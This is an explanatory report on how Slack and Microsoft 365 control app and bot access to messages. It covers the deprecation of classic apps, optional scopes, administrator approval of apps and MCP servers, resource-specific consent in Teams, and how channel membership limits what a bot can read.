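Slack retired legacy custom bots, an older type that companies set up inside a single workspace, on schedule and now rejects their requests. It planned to retire classic apps in September 2025. Slack's *Legacy bots and classic apps deprecation timeline adjustment* (2024) moved that date to March 31, 2026, which Slack then changed to May 25. Slack's *Classic apps deprecation timeline adjustment* (2025) postponed it again, to November 16, 2026. Slack then dropped the date in *Classic apps deprecation paused*, citing feedback from customers and developers, and promised that the apps would work "for the foreseeable future".

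Some of Slack's documentation still gives the November date. One page announces the pause at the top but warns further down that classic apps will stop working on November 16, 2026. In early December 2026, Slack still listed the retirement as "On hold", so classic apps and the umbrella scope remain in use. Administrators can find their workspace's classic apps under the "Deprecations" tab in its settings.

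Developers migrating an app have to look up the scope for each operation and event it uses, because Slack can't determine automatically which scopes the app needs. Old tokens convert to new ones only in the workspace where the developer built the app. Everywhere else, somebody has to reinstall it. According to GitLab's *Migrate Slack App from Classic App to Granular Bot Permissions App*, GitLab tried the new version of its Slack app in its own workspace first, and even there administrators had to reinstall it by hand.

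The biggest technical obstacle was the loss of the Real Time Messaging (RTM) API, which granular apps can't use. With RTM, a classic bot could hold a connection open and receive a stream of events from Slack. Granular apps receive only the kinds of event that their scopes cover, normally through web requests that Slack sends to the developer's server. This is better for privacy, but it forced developers to rewrite the code that receives events. Slack's requests also couldn't reach bots that ran behind a company firewall. Slack later offered Socket Mode, which delivers the new events over a connection that the app opens.

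Daniel Doubrovkine, a developer with many real-time bots and existing customers, called the migration "quite challenging". He created a second app and ran it alongside the old one on the same database. New customers got the granular version, while existing customers could switch by uninstalling the old app and installing the new one. His deadline was November 18, 2021, when Slack planned to start removing classic apps from the Marketplace. In Slack's timeline, the Marketplace requirement takes effect six months later, so that date seems to have slipped as well.

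Apps in the Marketplace also had to pass another review, for which Slack recommended building a separate test copy. Nobody could install the app for a short period during the switch. Slack could restore the old scopes if something went wrong, and it says the most common reason for doing so was that a developer had changed the settings before writing the new code.

Marketplace apps were easier to move in one respect, because each has a company behind it and Slack can threaten to remove the app. The Marketplace had just over 1,800 apps in October 2019. According to Elliott, customers used more than 500,000 custom apps in a typical week that September, all of which predated granular permissions. Slack hasn't published how many are still running. An internal app is simpler to move because it only has to work in one workspace, but someone at the company has to know it exists and understand its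 code. That problem probably accounted for much of the feedback that led to the pause.

Slack has continued to split broad scopes in newer parts of its platform. In early 2026, for example, it replaced `search:read` with several narrower scopes for one of its search methods.

### Scopes a person can decline

Granular permissions changed what developers could request, but the person installing an app still had to accept the whole list or not install it. That changed on March 16, 2026, when Slack announced optional scopes (*Optional scopes have landed*, 2026). Developers can now mark individual scopes as optional, and the consent page shows these separately from the required ones.

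The digest app could use this to offer summaries of private channels as an extra. The relevant part of its manifest, the file that describes an app's settings to Slack, would be:

```
"scopes": {
  "bot": ["chat:write", "channels:history", "groups:history"],
  "bot_optional": ["groups:history"]
}
```

The `bot` list contains every scope the app may receive, and `bot_optional` lists the ones that people can decline. If Priya declines `groups:history`, Slack still installs the app and issues a token with the other two scopes. The app can summarize public channels that its bot has joined, but a request for a private channel's messages fails with `missing_scope`.

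Developers have to prepare for users to grant only some of the scopes an app requests. *Give users the power to choose* (Hernandez, 2026) advises storing the list of granted scopes that Slack returns after installation and checking it before showing a feature. If a user asks for a summary of a private channel, the app can then explain which permission is missing and offer to request it instead of crashing. Developers also have more combinations to test, because the same app may have different permissions in every workspace or for every user who connects an account.

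Apps could already postpone requesting a scope. On December 2, 2025, PagerDuty, which makes incident-management software, added `files:read` to its Slack app. PagerDuty's *Slack Permission Changelog* says the app requests the scope only if a customer turns on certain settings on PagerDuty's website. This gives customers a choice, but PagerDuty had to build it. Slack's version puts the choice on the consent page, where people are already looking at permissions.

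Since taking a scope back means revoking the whole token, people have a good reason to start with fewer and approve more later.

The weakness is that the developer decides which scopes are optional. Every scope is required unless the developer changes it, so by default an app still presents an all-or-nothing choice. Slack's rule for the Marketplace is that a scope is required if the app breaks without it and optional if the app works better with it. A developer who wants the data has an incentive to classify the scope as required. Administrators can limit which optional scopes their users may choose, but they can't make a required scope optional.

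An optional scope is also as broad as any other. Priya can refuse to let the digest app read private channels, but she can't use the consent page to approve only the project channel.

### Permissions broader than the task

An app can request the smallest scope available and still get far more data than it needs. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) tried to measure how common this is. They installed 62 apps from the Google Workspace Marketplace, recorded what each one requested, and judged from its description what it needed. Fifty, or 81%, requested more than they needed. Zoom, for example, requested permission to view, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar a user could access, though its job was to schedule and list Zoom meetings.

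This measures the apps' permissions, which may differ from the data they actually collected. For most apps, the researchers couldn't see what the developer's server fetched. They examined 11 randomly chosen apps more closely and could read the source code of three. One of the three, the teaching platform Canvas, requested full access to Google Drive but read only the files that students selected for their assignments. The evidence for the other eight was partial but fitted the same pattern.

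The 81% figure is rough for other reasons too. The researchers chose apps for variety and stopped when ten in a row added no new kind of data, so the sample isn't random. An app's description may also omit a feature that needs one of its permissions, which would make the app seem to request more than it needs. Still, these errors would have to be large to make "most" wrong for this set of apps.

There's no comparable figure for Slack. Li and colleagues later looked at 218 apps, including 53 from Slack's marketplace, but they combined the Slack results with those for Google, Trello and GitHub. They tested which restrictions each app could work under, and concluded that 161 could work with filtered data, such as only files of a certain type, and that 176 needed only certain kinds of action.

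Of the 218 apps in the study, 135 needed access only when the user did something, 68 needed it on a schedule, and nine needed it once, at installation. Only six needed it at unpredictable times. A Slack token, however, works at any hour for as long as it's valid. The daily summary bot needs its token for a few seconds each morning, but someone who stole the token could use it all day.

OAuthHub, built by Li and colleagues, moves the filtering to the user's phone or computer. The app declares in advance which data it needs and when. A program on the user's device fetches the data from Google with an ordinary broad permission, removes everything outside the declaration, and sends the rest to the app. The researchers had 18 students write such declarations and ran them on their own data. The declarations removed 96% of 500 emails and 97% of 97 calendar events, which gives some idea of how much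 irrelevant data a broad permission can expose.

Narrower requests may also make people more willing to install an app, as Hernandez claims without giving numbers. In a survey of about 100 people, Li and colleagues found that 42.5% would probably refuse Zoom's ordinary request for calendar access, compared with 12.0% for the filtered version. People often click through consent pages they say they care about in surveys, so the real difference is probably smaller.

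OAuthHub doesn't suit a bot shared by a whole channel. It relies on the device of the person whose data the app uses, and that device may be off when somebody else makes a request. Li and colleagues exclude apps that need one person's data in response to other people's actions. The digest app would be one of those apps if it used Priya's token to answer her colleagues' questions while her laptop was closed, and any narrower permission would then have to come from Slack.

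## How administrators approve apps

Administrators can decide whether people may install an app with the scopes it requests, and can sometimes leave out some of those scopes. The organization's settings determine whether an app needs this approval.

### A request in Slack

Slack lets any member install apps by default, so Priya can install the digest app without asking anyone unless her company has changed the settings. If the app isn't in the Marketplace, Slack first shows a banner saying it hasn't reviewed the app. Once the app is installed, other members can connect their own accounts.

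A workspace owner can change this by ticking "Only allow pre-approved apps", a setting covered in Slack's *Manage app approval for your workspace*. Priya can then install approved apps immediately but has to request any others:

1. Priya clicks "Add to Slack" and gets a request form. Owners can require her to add a comment.
2. Slack sends the request to the workspace owners and to any members they have appointed as app managers. According to Slack's *Manage app requests for your workspace*, they see the app's name, Priya's name, the scopes and her comment.
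3. One of them approves or restricts the app. If some scopes are optional, the reviewer ticks the ones to allow.
4. Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, sends Priya the decision. If the answer is yes, she can install the app, choosing only among the optional scopes that the reviewer allowed.

Priya asked on her own behalf, but the decision applies to everyone in the workspace. Approving the app lets any member install it, while restricting it prevents everyone from installing or requesting it. Restricting an app doesn't remove it, so if somebody has already installed it, members can keep using it until an owner uninstalls it. An owner who restricts an app after hearing about a security problem could easily miss this.

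Companies that get many app requests can automate the decisions. According to Slack's *Guide to automation rules for app approval*, a rule can be based on the app's scopes, earlier decisions about it, its ID, and whether it's internal or from the Marketplace. The rule can then approve, restrict or dismiss the request, or send it to a person. For rules about scopes, the company first rates each scope as low, medium or high risk.

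These rules need careful wording. One of Slack's examples is "If previous resolution is not restricted, approve". An app that nobody has approved or restricted yet counts as "unresolved", not "restricted", so this rule, taken literally, would approve every new app. A safer rule would approve only apps whose scopes are all on the low-risk list.

### Organizations with many workspaces

On Slack's Enterprise plan, one organization can contain many workspaces. By default, members can install apps in any workspace they belong to. According to Slack's *Set organisation level policies for apps*, the organization's owners can require approval in every workspace and can limit members to Marketplace apps. They can also approve or restrict an app for the whole organization. A workspace can override the organization's decision only by restricting an app that the organization has approved, according to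 Slack's *admin.apps.approve method*.

The organization's administrators can also install an app centrally and then add it to individual workspaces. For some apps, the choice of workspaces doesn't limit access. Slack's *Manage apps in an Enterprise organisation* warns that apps using the admin, Discovery or SCIM interfaces can get the data they need without anybody adding them to a workspace. (Compliance tools use Discovery to read messages, and SCIM is a standard for managing user accounts.)

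Ordinary members can't install Slack apps with scopes that begin with `admin.`. One such scope, `admin.invites:read`, lets an app see a workspace's invitations and invitation requests. According to Slack's *admin.invites:read scope*, an administrator or owner of the organization has to install the app on the whole organization.

An app with the `admin.apps:write` scope can approve other apps, and Slack's *Managing app approvals* explains how a company can build one. Once an administrator installs it, Slack turns on app approval in every workspace and sends the requests to the app. Each request includes the scopes, any earlier decision and whether the developer is inside the company. If the app approves a request without listing the scopes to allow, Slack grants every requested scope, including optional ones. The app's token needs good protection, because anyone who stole it could approve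 a malicious app.

### External tool servers

Scopes limit what an app can do in Slack, but apps with a language model may also use other services. Many connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model find and call tools on another server. An MCP server might let the model search a customer database or open a support ticket.

Slack shows people which external MCP servers an app connects to. In a workspace without app approval, the person installing the app sees the servers' addresses on the consent page and accepts them all by clicking Install. In a workspace with approval, the reviewer can allow or deny each server separately, according to Slack's *Admin approval for apps with MCP servers*, and so can approve an app without a server they don't trust. Administrators can check the status of each server later, and any limits on who may use the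 app also apply to its servers.

An administrator can't tell from a server's address what the server can do. According to Slack, when a company connects a server to Slackbot, Slackbot automatically discovers the server's tools and calls them in response to people's prompts. A server might offer only a search tool when it is approved and add a tool for deleting records a month later. Slack requires another approval if an app adds a server on a different domain, but probably not if an approved server adds a tool.

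### When an approved app changes

Slack mostly ties approval to scopes. If the digest app's developer adds a scope, members may have to request the app again so that a reviewer can check the new list. If the reviewer restricts the new scopes, people can keep using the old version. In a workspace without app approval, any member can accept the new scopes through a link from the developer. Members can also request a restricted app again if its scopes change.

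| Change to an approved Slack app | Needs another approval? |
| --- | --- |
| It requests another scope | Yes |
| It adds an MCP server on a new domain | Yes |
| It adds an MCP server on an approved domain | Apparently not |
| A company's own app gets a new workflow step that uses its existing scopes | No |
| The developer changes its code, language model or instructions to the model | No |

Developers add scopes as they add agent features. On March 10, 2025, PagerDuty added `assistant:write` and `im:history` to its Slack app so people could ask it for help in direct messages. Sentry, an error-tracking company, requested more permissions for its Seer agent in 2026. According to Sentry's *Slack Permission Updates FAQ 2026* (2026), customers who decline the new required scopes can't mention the bot or chat with it in direct messages. If they decline the optional ones, the agent can't read threads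 when it answers.

Sentry customers who haven't accepted the new scopes can keep their existing installation. But they have to accept the scopes to reinstall the app, so an undecided administrator has a good reason not to uninstall it.

### Two gates in Microsoft 365

Suppose Priya wants a Teams version of the digest app to summarize her group chats. Her company has to decide who may use the app, which an administrator sets in the Teams admin center, and what data it can access, which an administrator sets in Entra. These decisions are easy to confuse because people call both "approving the app," and in a small company the same person may make both.

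An administrator can make an app available to everyone, to particular people or groups, or to nobody. The Teams and Microsoft 365 admin centers used to have separate availability settings, which sometimes conflicted. Microsoft (2026) has been combining them so that one policy covers an app or agent in Teams, Outlook and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Making the app available to Priya doesn't let it read her chats. For that it needs a permission such as the delegated `Chat.Read`, and somebody has to consent to it:

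| | With consent in Entra | Without consent in Entra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available to Priya in Teams | The app works and can read her chats | She can talk to the bot, but it can't read her chats |
| Blocked in Teams | She can't use it in Teams, but its permission remains in Entra | She can't use it, and it has no access |

Blocking an app in Teams can therefore leave its data access in place. This matters most for application permissions, because the developer's server can use them without anyone opening the app. To end that access, an administrator should also remove the consent in Entra. (Resource-specific permissions follow a separate route, in which the owner of a team or chat can consent.)

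Microsoft (2025) announced that from October 2025 the Teams admin center, where administrators manage apps, would show a risk rating for each permission and an overall privilege level for each app or agent. The ratings don't block anything. For agents, a Global Administrator consents to the permissions, and then someone with the AI Administrator role can deploy the agent.

### What users can approve in Entra

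Until mid-2025, a user in a tenant with Microsoft's default settings could let a third-party app read any file that user could open. Microsoft (2025) announced in June that it would change the default between mid-July and August. Users would need an administrator's consent before a third-party app could access their files and SharePoint sites. Companies that had already blocked user consent or written their own rules kept their settings.

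Microsoft's default still lets users approve many permissions. Longo and colleagues describe the change more broadly, saying that users can no longer install any new application. That may be true in their own university's tenant.

Microsoft has since extended the list twice. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* covers mail, Teams chats and meetings, and Microsoft (2026) added contacts and tasks. The dates and counts below come from Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*, a blog post by the systems engineer Tobias Asböck:

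| Date | Data for which users now need an administrator's consent | Permissions added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Files and SharePoint sites | 4 |
| November 2025 | Mail, calendars, Teams chats and online meetings | 24 |
| June 2026 | Contacts, relevant people and tasks | 8 |

Under the current default, Priya can't approve `Chat.Read` for the digest app. She can ask an administrator to approve it, and Microsoft recommends that companies set up a workflow for these requests. If she had approved an app's access to her contacts before the 2026 change, the app would still have that access, because the change didn't affect existing consents.

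The list restricts reading much more than sending. It includes `Mail.Read` and `Chat.Read` but not `Mail.Send` or `ChannelMessage.Send`, so users can probably still let an app send email or post in channels under their names. The gap is strange if the aim is to protect a company from bad apps, though the announcements are mostly about data exposure.

Microsoft makes an exception for six popular mail programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird, and lets users approve mailbox access for them. But if Microsoft considers a user's consent request risky, it sends the request to an administrator even if the user could normally approve it. Microsoft's *Implement and configure consent settings* says this is on by default.

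The main setting for user consent is in the Entra admin center, under "Consent and permissions". New tenants start with "Let Microsoft manage your consent settings", which lets Microsoft change the list of permissions users can consent to without the customer doing anything. A company can write a stricter policy, but it has to check how its policies combine, because Microsoft evaluates each one separately and a user needs only one that allows the request. For example, if one policy excludes `Mail.Read` and another that applies to the same user allows it, the user can consent.

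### What a marketplace review can check

An administrator who doesn't have time to investigate an app may rely on the platform's review. For each scope an app requests, Slack requires an existing feature that its reviewers can test or watch in a demonstration. Developers who request the history scopes must also show how they handle and retain data. Slack scrutinizes these apps more closely if they also use AI, and it forbids developers to train language models on Slack data.

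Slack can enforce the scopes it has reviewed. According to Slack, if a developer adds a scope to a published app before Slack approves that scope, anyone who tries to install the new version gets the error `unapproved_scope`. The rules on data are much harder to enforce, because the code runs on the developer's servers and can change after the review. Slack can log that the digest app fetched 100 messages, but it can't detect whether the developer then deleted them, sold them or trained a model on them.

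Slack has more control over apps that run on its own infrastructure. Its approval process for these apps includes the outside domains they can contact, so a reviewer can see where data might go, but not what happens to it after it gets there.

Many harmless apps never go through a marketplace review. A company's internal apps usually have no reason to, and since July 2026 Slack has required at least ten installations on active workspaces before it will review an app. The first customers of any new Marketplace app therefore have to install it unreviewed. The warning banner means that Slack hasn't examined the app, which is weak evidence that anything is wrong with it.

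### Unusual permissions among Microsoft 365 apps

Administrators could judge an app's request better if they knew which permissions similar apps request. Longo and colleagues provide some of this information for Microsoft 365 by comparing 1,069 apps. Microsoft's marketplace listed 8,232 add-ins in September 2025, but it publishes descriptions rather than full lists of permissions, so the researchers had to look for permissions elsewhere, including in the Teams and SharePoint stores.

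How much an administrator sees about an app's permissions before installing it can depend on the store. One study looked at installing the Wikipedia app through Word, Teams and the general marketplace, and only Teams gave any information about the app's permissions.

The 1,069 apps requested between 1 and 32 permissions each, and apps with similar purposes often requested very different numbers. For example, almost 40% of the AI translation apps requested a single permission, while others with similar features requested 10 to 20.

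The researchers then ran three anomaly-detection algorithms within each group of similar apps. All three flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%, as having unusual permissions. The researchers stress that a flagged app isn't necessarily malicious. An app can also be flagged because it requests unusually few permissions or has a feature that its competitors lack.

Each permission received a score from 0 to 1 showing how unusual it made an app. If a fraction *p* of the *N* apps in a group request a permission, an app that requests it scores log(1/*p*) / log *N*. In a group of 20 apps, a permission that only one app requests scores 1, and one that half of them request scores about 0.23. An app also gets a high score for not requesting a permission that nearly all the others request.

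Longo and colleagues examined eight flagged apps by hand. One was Vacation Tracker, which had an application permission to read and change every calendar in the organization. Another was Officely, a desk-booking app that could remove people from any chat and delete any chat message. The researchers say that six of the eight apps had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions support only four. They judge the permissions of three of the others appropriate and say the remaining app requested too little.

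Two of the apps they considered appropriate, Brochesia and Vizerto, stood out because they requested only resource-specific permissions. These permissions are among the safest, but so few apps use them that the algorithms treated them as a warning sign. By contrast, HubSpot and Applauz, both self-described notification tools, requested permission to read Teams conversations but ranked among the least unusual apps because many other notification tools did the same.

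An administrator could reasonably use such scores to decide which requests to review first, but the scores would be a poor basis for automatic decisions. The researchers also looked only at the permissions apps had, so a high score doesn't show how an app used them.

### Scope lists for agents

An administrator can read the original digest app's scope list and description and guess fairly well what it will do. It reads the project channel once a week and posts a summary. The developer has to change the code to make it do anything else.

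Suppose the developer replaces most of that code with an agent that uses a language model to decide what to read and post in response to people's requests. The app can keep the same two scopes, `groups:history` and `chat:write`, so Slack doesn't require a new approval. These scopes still limit what the agent can do, so it can't delete a channel, for example. But the reviewer can't tell which of the messages it has access to the agent will read, how much of them it will repeat, or whose requests it will carry out.

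Some scopes reveal agent features. `assistant:write` shows that an app can act as an assistant in Slack, and `mcp:connect` shows that it connects to MCP servers. Their absence is only weak evidence that an app doesn't use a language model, because an app with a history scope can fetch messages to the developer's server and send them to a model from there without further permission from Slack.

Testing an agent helps less than testing an ordinary app because the agent may give a good summary in the test, then read other messages or take another action when a request is worded differently. The developer can also switch to a new model the day after the test. It helps to ask which company runs the model, how long that company keeps the messages, and which actions the agent takes without a person's approval, but the customer usually can't verify the answers.

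It's safer to use limits that don't require predicting the model's behavior. On the Enterprise plan, Slack lets administrators choose who can use an app and is gradually introducing a setting for which channels it can be used in. Slack gives the example of keeping AI apps out of channels where the company has blocked the use of AI. Priya's company could start the new digest agent with her project team in one channel and expand access after seeing how it behaves. The user setting controls only who can start an interaction with the app, so everybody else in the channel could still read its answers.

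## Channel membership as the limit on what a bot can read

An administrator approves the digest app once, but members can later add it to more channels, and the app can then read those channels too. In Teams, a bot could at first read only messages that mentioned it, not everything in the channels it belonged to, but Microsoft has since given developers ways to get the rest of the conversation.

### Bots, people and public channels in Slack

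In Slack, a bot token can read only the conversations the bot is a member of. A user token can read every public channel, but membership still limits which private conversations it can read.

Slack's scope descriptions don't distinguish between bot tokens and user tokens. Slack's *channels:history scope* defines the scope as covering public channels "that your Slack app has been added to", and Slack's *im:history scope* has the same wording for direct messages. Both descriptions are accurate for a bot token. But if an employee named Ana gives an app a user token with `im:history`, the app can read her direct messages with colleagues, even though nobody has added the app to those conversations.

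Slack can also send an app new messages as people post them. Slack says it delivers a message only if the bot or person behind one of the app's tokens belongs to the channel. An app using a person's token can fetch the history of a public channel that person hasn't joined, but to follow the channel, it has to request new messages repeatedly.

Bot tokens for classic Slack apps can fetch the archives of direct messages and group direct messages but not of channels. In this one respect, the old umbrella scope gives less access than the scopes that replaced it.

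### Who adds the bot

Any member of a private channel can normally add a bot to it without involving an administrator or the channel's creator. MonikaBalogh, of the monitoring company Dynatrace, tells the company's customers to open the channel's details, go to the Integrations tab and choose "Add an App".

A bot with the `channels:join` scope can join a public channel without an invitation. The app calls Slack's *conversations.join method* with the channel's ID, and Slack adds the bot.

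An app can repeat this request for every public channel it finds. Plain, which makes customer support software, has an operation called *bulkJoinSlackChannels* that makes its bot join every channel it can access, and recommends using it just after installation. That's reasonable for a product that has to watch many customer channels, but it means the developer's software controls which channels the bot joins. An administrator who approves `channels:history` and `channels:join` together should assume that the app can read every public channel in the workspace.

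By contrast, `chat:write.public` affects only posting, so a bot could announce an outage in a channel it hasn't joined and never see anyone's reply.

### How much history comes with an invitation

The person who invites a bot to a channel can't stop it from reading older messages. An app can limit its request to messages sent after a certain date, but the app chooses that date.

The speed at which an app can copy an archive depends on where the app comes from. Slack allows Marketplace apps and a company's internal apps at least 50 history requests a minute, and recommends fetching no more than 200 messages at a time. At that rate, a channel with 50,000 messages takes about five minutes. (Replies in threads need separate requests.)

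On May 29, 2025, Slack limited new commercial apps outside the Marketplace to one request a minute, with at most 15 messages per request. Such an app would need about 56 hours to read the same channel. This makes copying a whole workspace impractical, but a developer willing to wait could still copy a single private channel. Existing installations kept the old, much higher limit.

If a channel's history is sensitive, the safest option is to create a new channel for the work the bot needs to see. Removing the bot later stops further requests, but it doesn't delete what the developer has already copied.

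### Mention-only delivery in Teams

By default, a Teams bot in a channel or group chat receives only the messages that mention it, so each author decides which of their own messages the bot gets. If Ana asks a bot to schedule an interview, her colleague Ben's comments about the candidate don't go to the bot's developer unless Ben mentions the bot too.

This default protects people well, but it rules out a lot of useful software. The digest app couldn't summarize a channel from the few messages addressed to it. Before resource-specific consent, its developer would have needed a permission covering the whole tenant. Kramer (2020), a product manager at Microsoft, announced the alternative on November 9, 2020, in *Announcing general availability of Microsoft Teams Resource-specific consent and read channel messages*. Kramer wrote that developers wanted to read messages without having to "beg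 an admin" for tenant-wide access.

A developer requests resource-specific consent (RSC) in the app's manifest:

```
"authorization": {
  "permissions": {
    "resourceSpecific": [
      { "type": "Application", "name": "ChannelMessage.Read.Group" }
    ]
  }
}
```

When somebody adds an app to a team and consents to `ChannelMessage.Read.Group`, the app can read that team's channel messages, including replies, reactions and attachments. This is an application permission, so nobody has to be signed in. A separate permission, `ChatMessage.Read.Chat`, covers a single chat.

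At first these permissions only let an app fetch messages from Microsoft Graph. Microsoft later extended them to bots, so that Teams sends the bot every message in the chat or the team's standard channels, even when the bot isn't mentioned. Microsoft's *Receive all conversation messages* warns developers who already used the chat permission with Graph that their bots will receive all messages after a new installation unless they add code to ignore them.

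Microsoft's sample code for discarding messages that don't mention the bot runs on the developer's server, after Teams has sent the messages there. A bot that replies only when mentioned may therefore still receive the whole conversation.

Microsoft prohibits apps from using these permissions to extract large amounts of customer data, and it requires an app's description to explain how the bot uses what it reads. Apps must meet both conditions to enter the Teams store, but internal apps bypass the store.

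### Who can consent to RSC

Kramer wrote that team owners grant this consent. Microsoft's current documentation is inconsistent. One passage allows only the owner of the team or chat to consent to application permissions under RSC, but a table on the same page also allows team members, any member of a chat, and the organizer or a presenter of a meeting. Microsoft tells ordinary users that whoever adds such a bot, "whether it's you or another member", must consent on behalf of the conversation.

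Whether an ordinary member can let an app read a conversation may depend on the tenant. Administrators can restrict resource-specific consent (RSC) for teams and for chats, and in 2024 Microsoft moved both controls to PowerShell, a command-line tool. A company that hasn't checked these settings should assume that ordinary members can grant this access.

RSC permissions don't appear in the Entra admin center with an app's other permissions. Administrators can see which ones an app requests on the app's page in the Teams admin center, and users can see them in the app's information window in Teams. Someone who checks only Entra could conclude that an app can't read messages when it's reading them in several teams.

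How a bot is installed can also affect which messages it receives. In the forum thread *When I install my app to a second channel in Teams*, markofarl described a bot that received every message in a team until a user installed it again in one channel. After that, it received only mentions in that channel, with no error or log entry to show the change. A Microsoft employee replied that this was intended, because a channel-level installation follows the mention-only rule even if the bot is already installed for the whole team.

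### Private and shared channels in Teams

RSC covers a team, but private and shared channels have their own member lists, which may include people outside the team. In the forum thread *Issue with Teams RSC Permission TeamMember.Read.Group* (2025), a Microsoft employee wrote on November 7 that RSC worked only in standard channels. On November 25, the same employee wrote that support for shared channels was in public preview and that private channels would follow in January.

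Teams now works like Slack in that somebody has to add the app to each private or shared channel. According to Microsoft, both owners and members can do this, and a setting lets owners control who may. If nobody has added the app, its requests fail with the message "app not enabled in this channel". The developer also has to declare in the manifest that the app supports these channels. In August 2026 Microsoft announced a list in the Teams admin center of internal apps without this declaration.

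The change disrupted some products. In January 2026 Pylon, a customer support company, told its customers that Microsoft had changed bot permissions without notice and that Pylon's bot could no longer post in shared and private channels. As a workaround, Pylon asked customers to create a service account (a user account for software) and add it to their shared channels.

Once somebody has added an app to a private channel, RSC lets it read the messages there, but Teams doesn't send it new ones as they arrive. In *Teams Bot*, Jesus GL (2026) describes testing this in March. The bot received every message in standard channels. In a private channel, it could fetch messages with the same permission but received only mentions, and its request for a Graph subscription, which notifies an app of each new message, failed. Jesus GL noted that subscribing worked with a tenant-wide permission. A Microsoft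 moderator confirmed that live delivery from private channels requires `ChannelMessage.Read.All`, an administrator's consent and a request form for what Microsoft calls protected APIs.

*Bot not receiving message events in shared channels (RSC)* (deepak_nayak, 2026), a question posted the same day, seems to contradict this. It describes a bot that had been granted `ChannelMessage.Read.All` but still received only mentions in shared channels. A Microsoft employee answered that neither RSC nor Graph subscriptions provided live messages there, and suggested checking for new messages every 60 seconds. Later, the same employee advised anyone with 60 or more channels to rely mainly on Graph subscriptions.

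The most likely explanation is that the permission only allows an app to create a subscription, and deepak_nayak doesn't mention having created one. For private channels, Jesus GL's test is better evidence than either reply. The answer for shared channels is still unclear from the thread, so a developer should test them before promising anything to customers.

The limit on RSC probably still applies. Microsoft's *Apps for shared and private channels* lists the refused subscription as expected behavior and tells developers to fetch messages on demand instead. Microsoft's July 2026 announcement about apps in private channels doesn't mention a change to message delivery.

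This limit doesn't protect privacy, because an app that checks a private channel every minute gets the same messages as one with live delivery, up to a minute later. Microsoft allows each app 60 such requests a minute per tenant, enough to check 60 channels once a minute or 600 every ten minutes. But the limit gives developers who need instant delivery a reason to request access to every team in the organization. The narrow permission is therefore least convenient in private channels, where a company would most want apps to use it.

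### Five conversations under four permissions

For example, a small company might have five conversations. The channels #general and #launch are public, and everyone is in #general. Ana and Ben are in the private channel #hiring, Ana and Cy are in the private channel #reorg, and Ana and Dee have a direct message. The company's bot is a member of #general and #hiring.

In this example, the Slack app has all four history scopes on whichever token it uses. For the Teams columns, the four channels are in one team, the public ones are standard channels, and Ana and Dee have a one-to-one chat. Somebody has installed the app in the team with `ChannelMessage.Read.Group` and added it to #hiring. The last column shows an app with the tenant-wide permission `ChannelMessage.Read.All`.

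| Conversation | Slack bot token | Ana's Slack user token | RSC in one team | Tenant-wide channel permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| #general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| #launch | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| #hiring | Yes | Yes | Yes, by fetching | Yes |
| #reorg | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ana and Dee | No | Yes | No | No, needs `Chat.Read.All` |

Each column follows from a condition. Let *S* be the types of conversation that the app's scopes or permissions cover, and let *M(c)* be the members of conversation *c*, including any bots or apps that somebody has added. *T* is the set of channels in the team. The app can read these sets of conversations:

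```
Slack bot token:    { c : type(c) ∈ S  and  bot ∈ M(c) }

Slack user token:   { c : type(c) ∈ S  and  (Ana ∈ M(c)  or  c is public) }

RSC in one team:    { c : type(c) ∈ S  and  c ∈ T
                          and  (c is standard  or  app ∈ M(c)) }

Tenant-wide:        { c : type(c) ∈ S }
```

The bot token can read a channel only if both halves of the condition hold. If the developer leaves out `groups:history`, private channels drop out of *S* and the bot can read only #general, even though it's still a member of #hiring. If Cy invites the bot to #reorg, it can read that channel too, without any change to the scopes. If the app has `channels:join`, the bot can join #launch at any time, which makes "bot ∈ M(c)" true for that channel.

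Ana's token reads all five conversations because Ana is in every private one. Ben's would read #general, #launch and #hiring, and Dee's would read #general, #launch and the direct message. A consent page would show all three people the same four scopes. Managers and administrators often have the widest access, so a company should be most careful about which apps they connect.

Somebody would have to add the Slack bot to #launch, whereas installing a Teams app with resource-specific consent (RSC) for a team covers every standard channel, including ones people create later. A company that wanted the Teams app in #general but not #launch would have to move one of the channels to another team or make #launch private.

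Tenant-wide read permissions don't depend on channel membership. With `ChannelMessage.Read.All`, an app can use one Graph operation to get the messages from all of a team's public and private channels, and it can do the same for every other team in the company. Chats outside channels require a different permission. According to Microsoft, an app with `Chat.Read.All` can fetch the messages from every chat a given user takes part in, including one-to-one, group and meeting chats.

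### What members notice and agree to

The membership check can only enforce people's decisions about who belongs in a channel. It works best when members know that a bot has been added and understand what that allows it to do.

Channel members may not know that a bot is present. When Chen and colleagues examined Slack and Teams in 2021, neither platform notified people when someone installed a new app, and the list of installed apps was often in a secondary menu. Teams now has an Apps tab in each channel's settings where members can check. But most people have little reason to open those settings, and those who joined after the bot may never have heard it discussed.

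Cy could check every menu in #reorg and find no sign of an app that reads the channel through Ana's user token or, in Teams, through a tenant-wide permission.

When Ana adds the bot to #hiring, it can also read what Ben writes there, including what he wrote about candidates years earlier. Ben doesn't have to approve the bot and can't exempt his messages. Similarly, Ana's user token lets the app read both sides of her direct message conversation with Dee, although Dee hasn't authorized the app.

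Ben already trusts Ana with these messages, since she could copy any of them and send them to someone else. That is a fair reason to let members add bots without a vote. But when Ana forwards a message, she has read it and decided to share it. When she adds a bot, perhaps to get interview reminders, that one decision gives it access to thousands of messages she hasn't considered, and the access continues after she has forgotten about the bot.

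The mention-only default in Teams avoids this problem because each person decides separately whether to show the bot a message. That protection is hard to keep for a bot that needs the whole conversation. A company can at least require whoever adds such a bot to tell the channel's members first and explain what it reads.

### Guests and other organizations

People from outside the company make this harder because they may work under different rules about apps. A contractor who joins #launch as a guest can't stop a bot there from reading their messages, even if their own employer doesn't allow that app.

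Suppose the company uses Slack Connect to share #launch with an advertising agency. Each organization installs its own apps, and an app in the channel receives messages from people at both organizations. The company's administrators have no say over the agency's bots, however carefully they approve their own. If the two organizations later disconnect the channel, each keeps access to the earlier messages, so the agency's apps can presumably still read them.

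If the company sets #launch to private and the agency leaves it public on its side, Slack's rules appear to let an app at the agency read the channel with any full employee's user token, even if that employee has never joined. The agency's bot could also add itself with `channels:join`. Staff at the company would see a private channel and might reasonably assume that access required an invitation.

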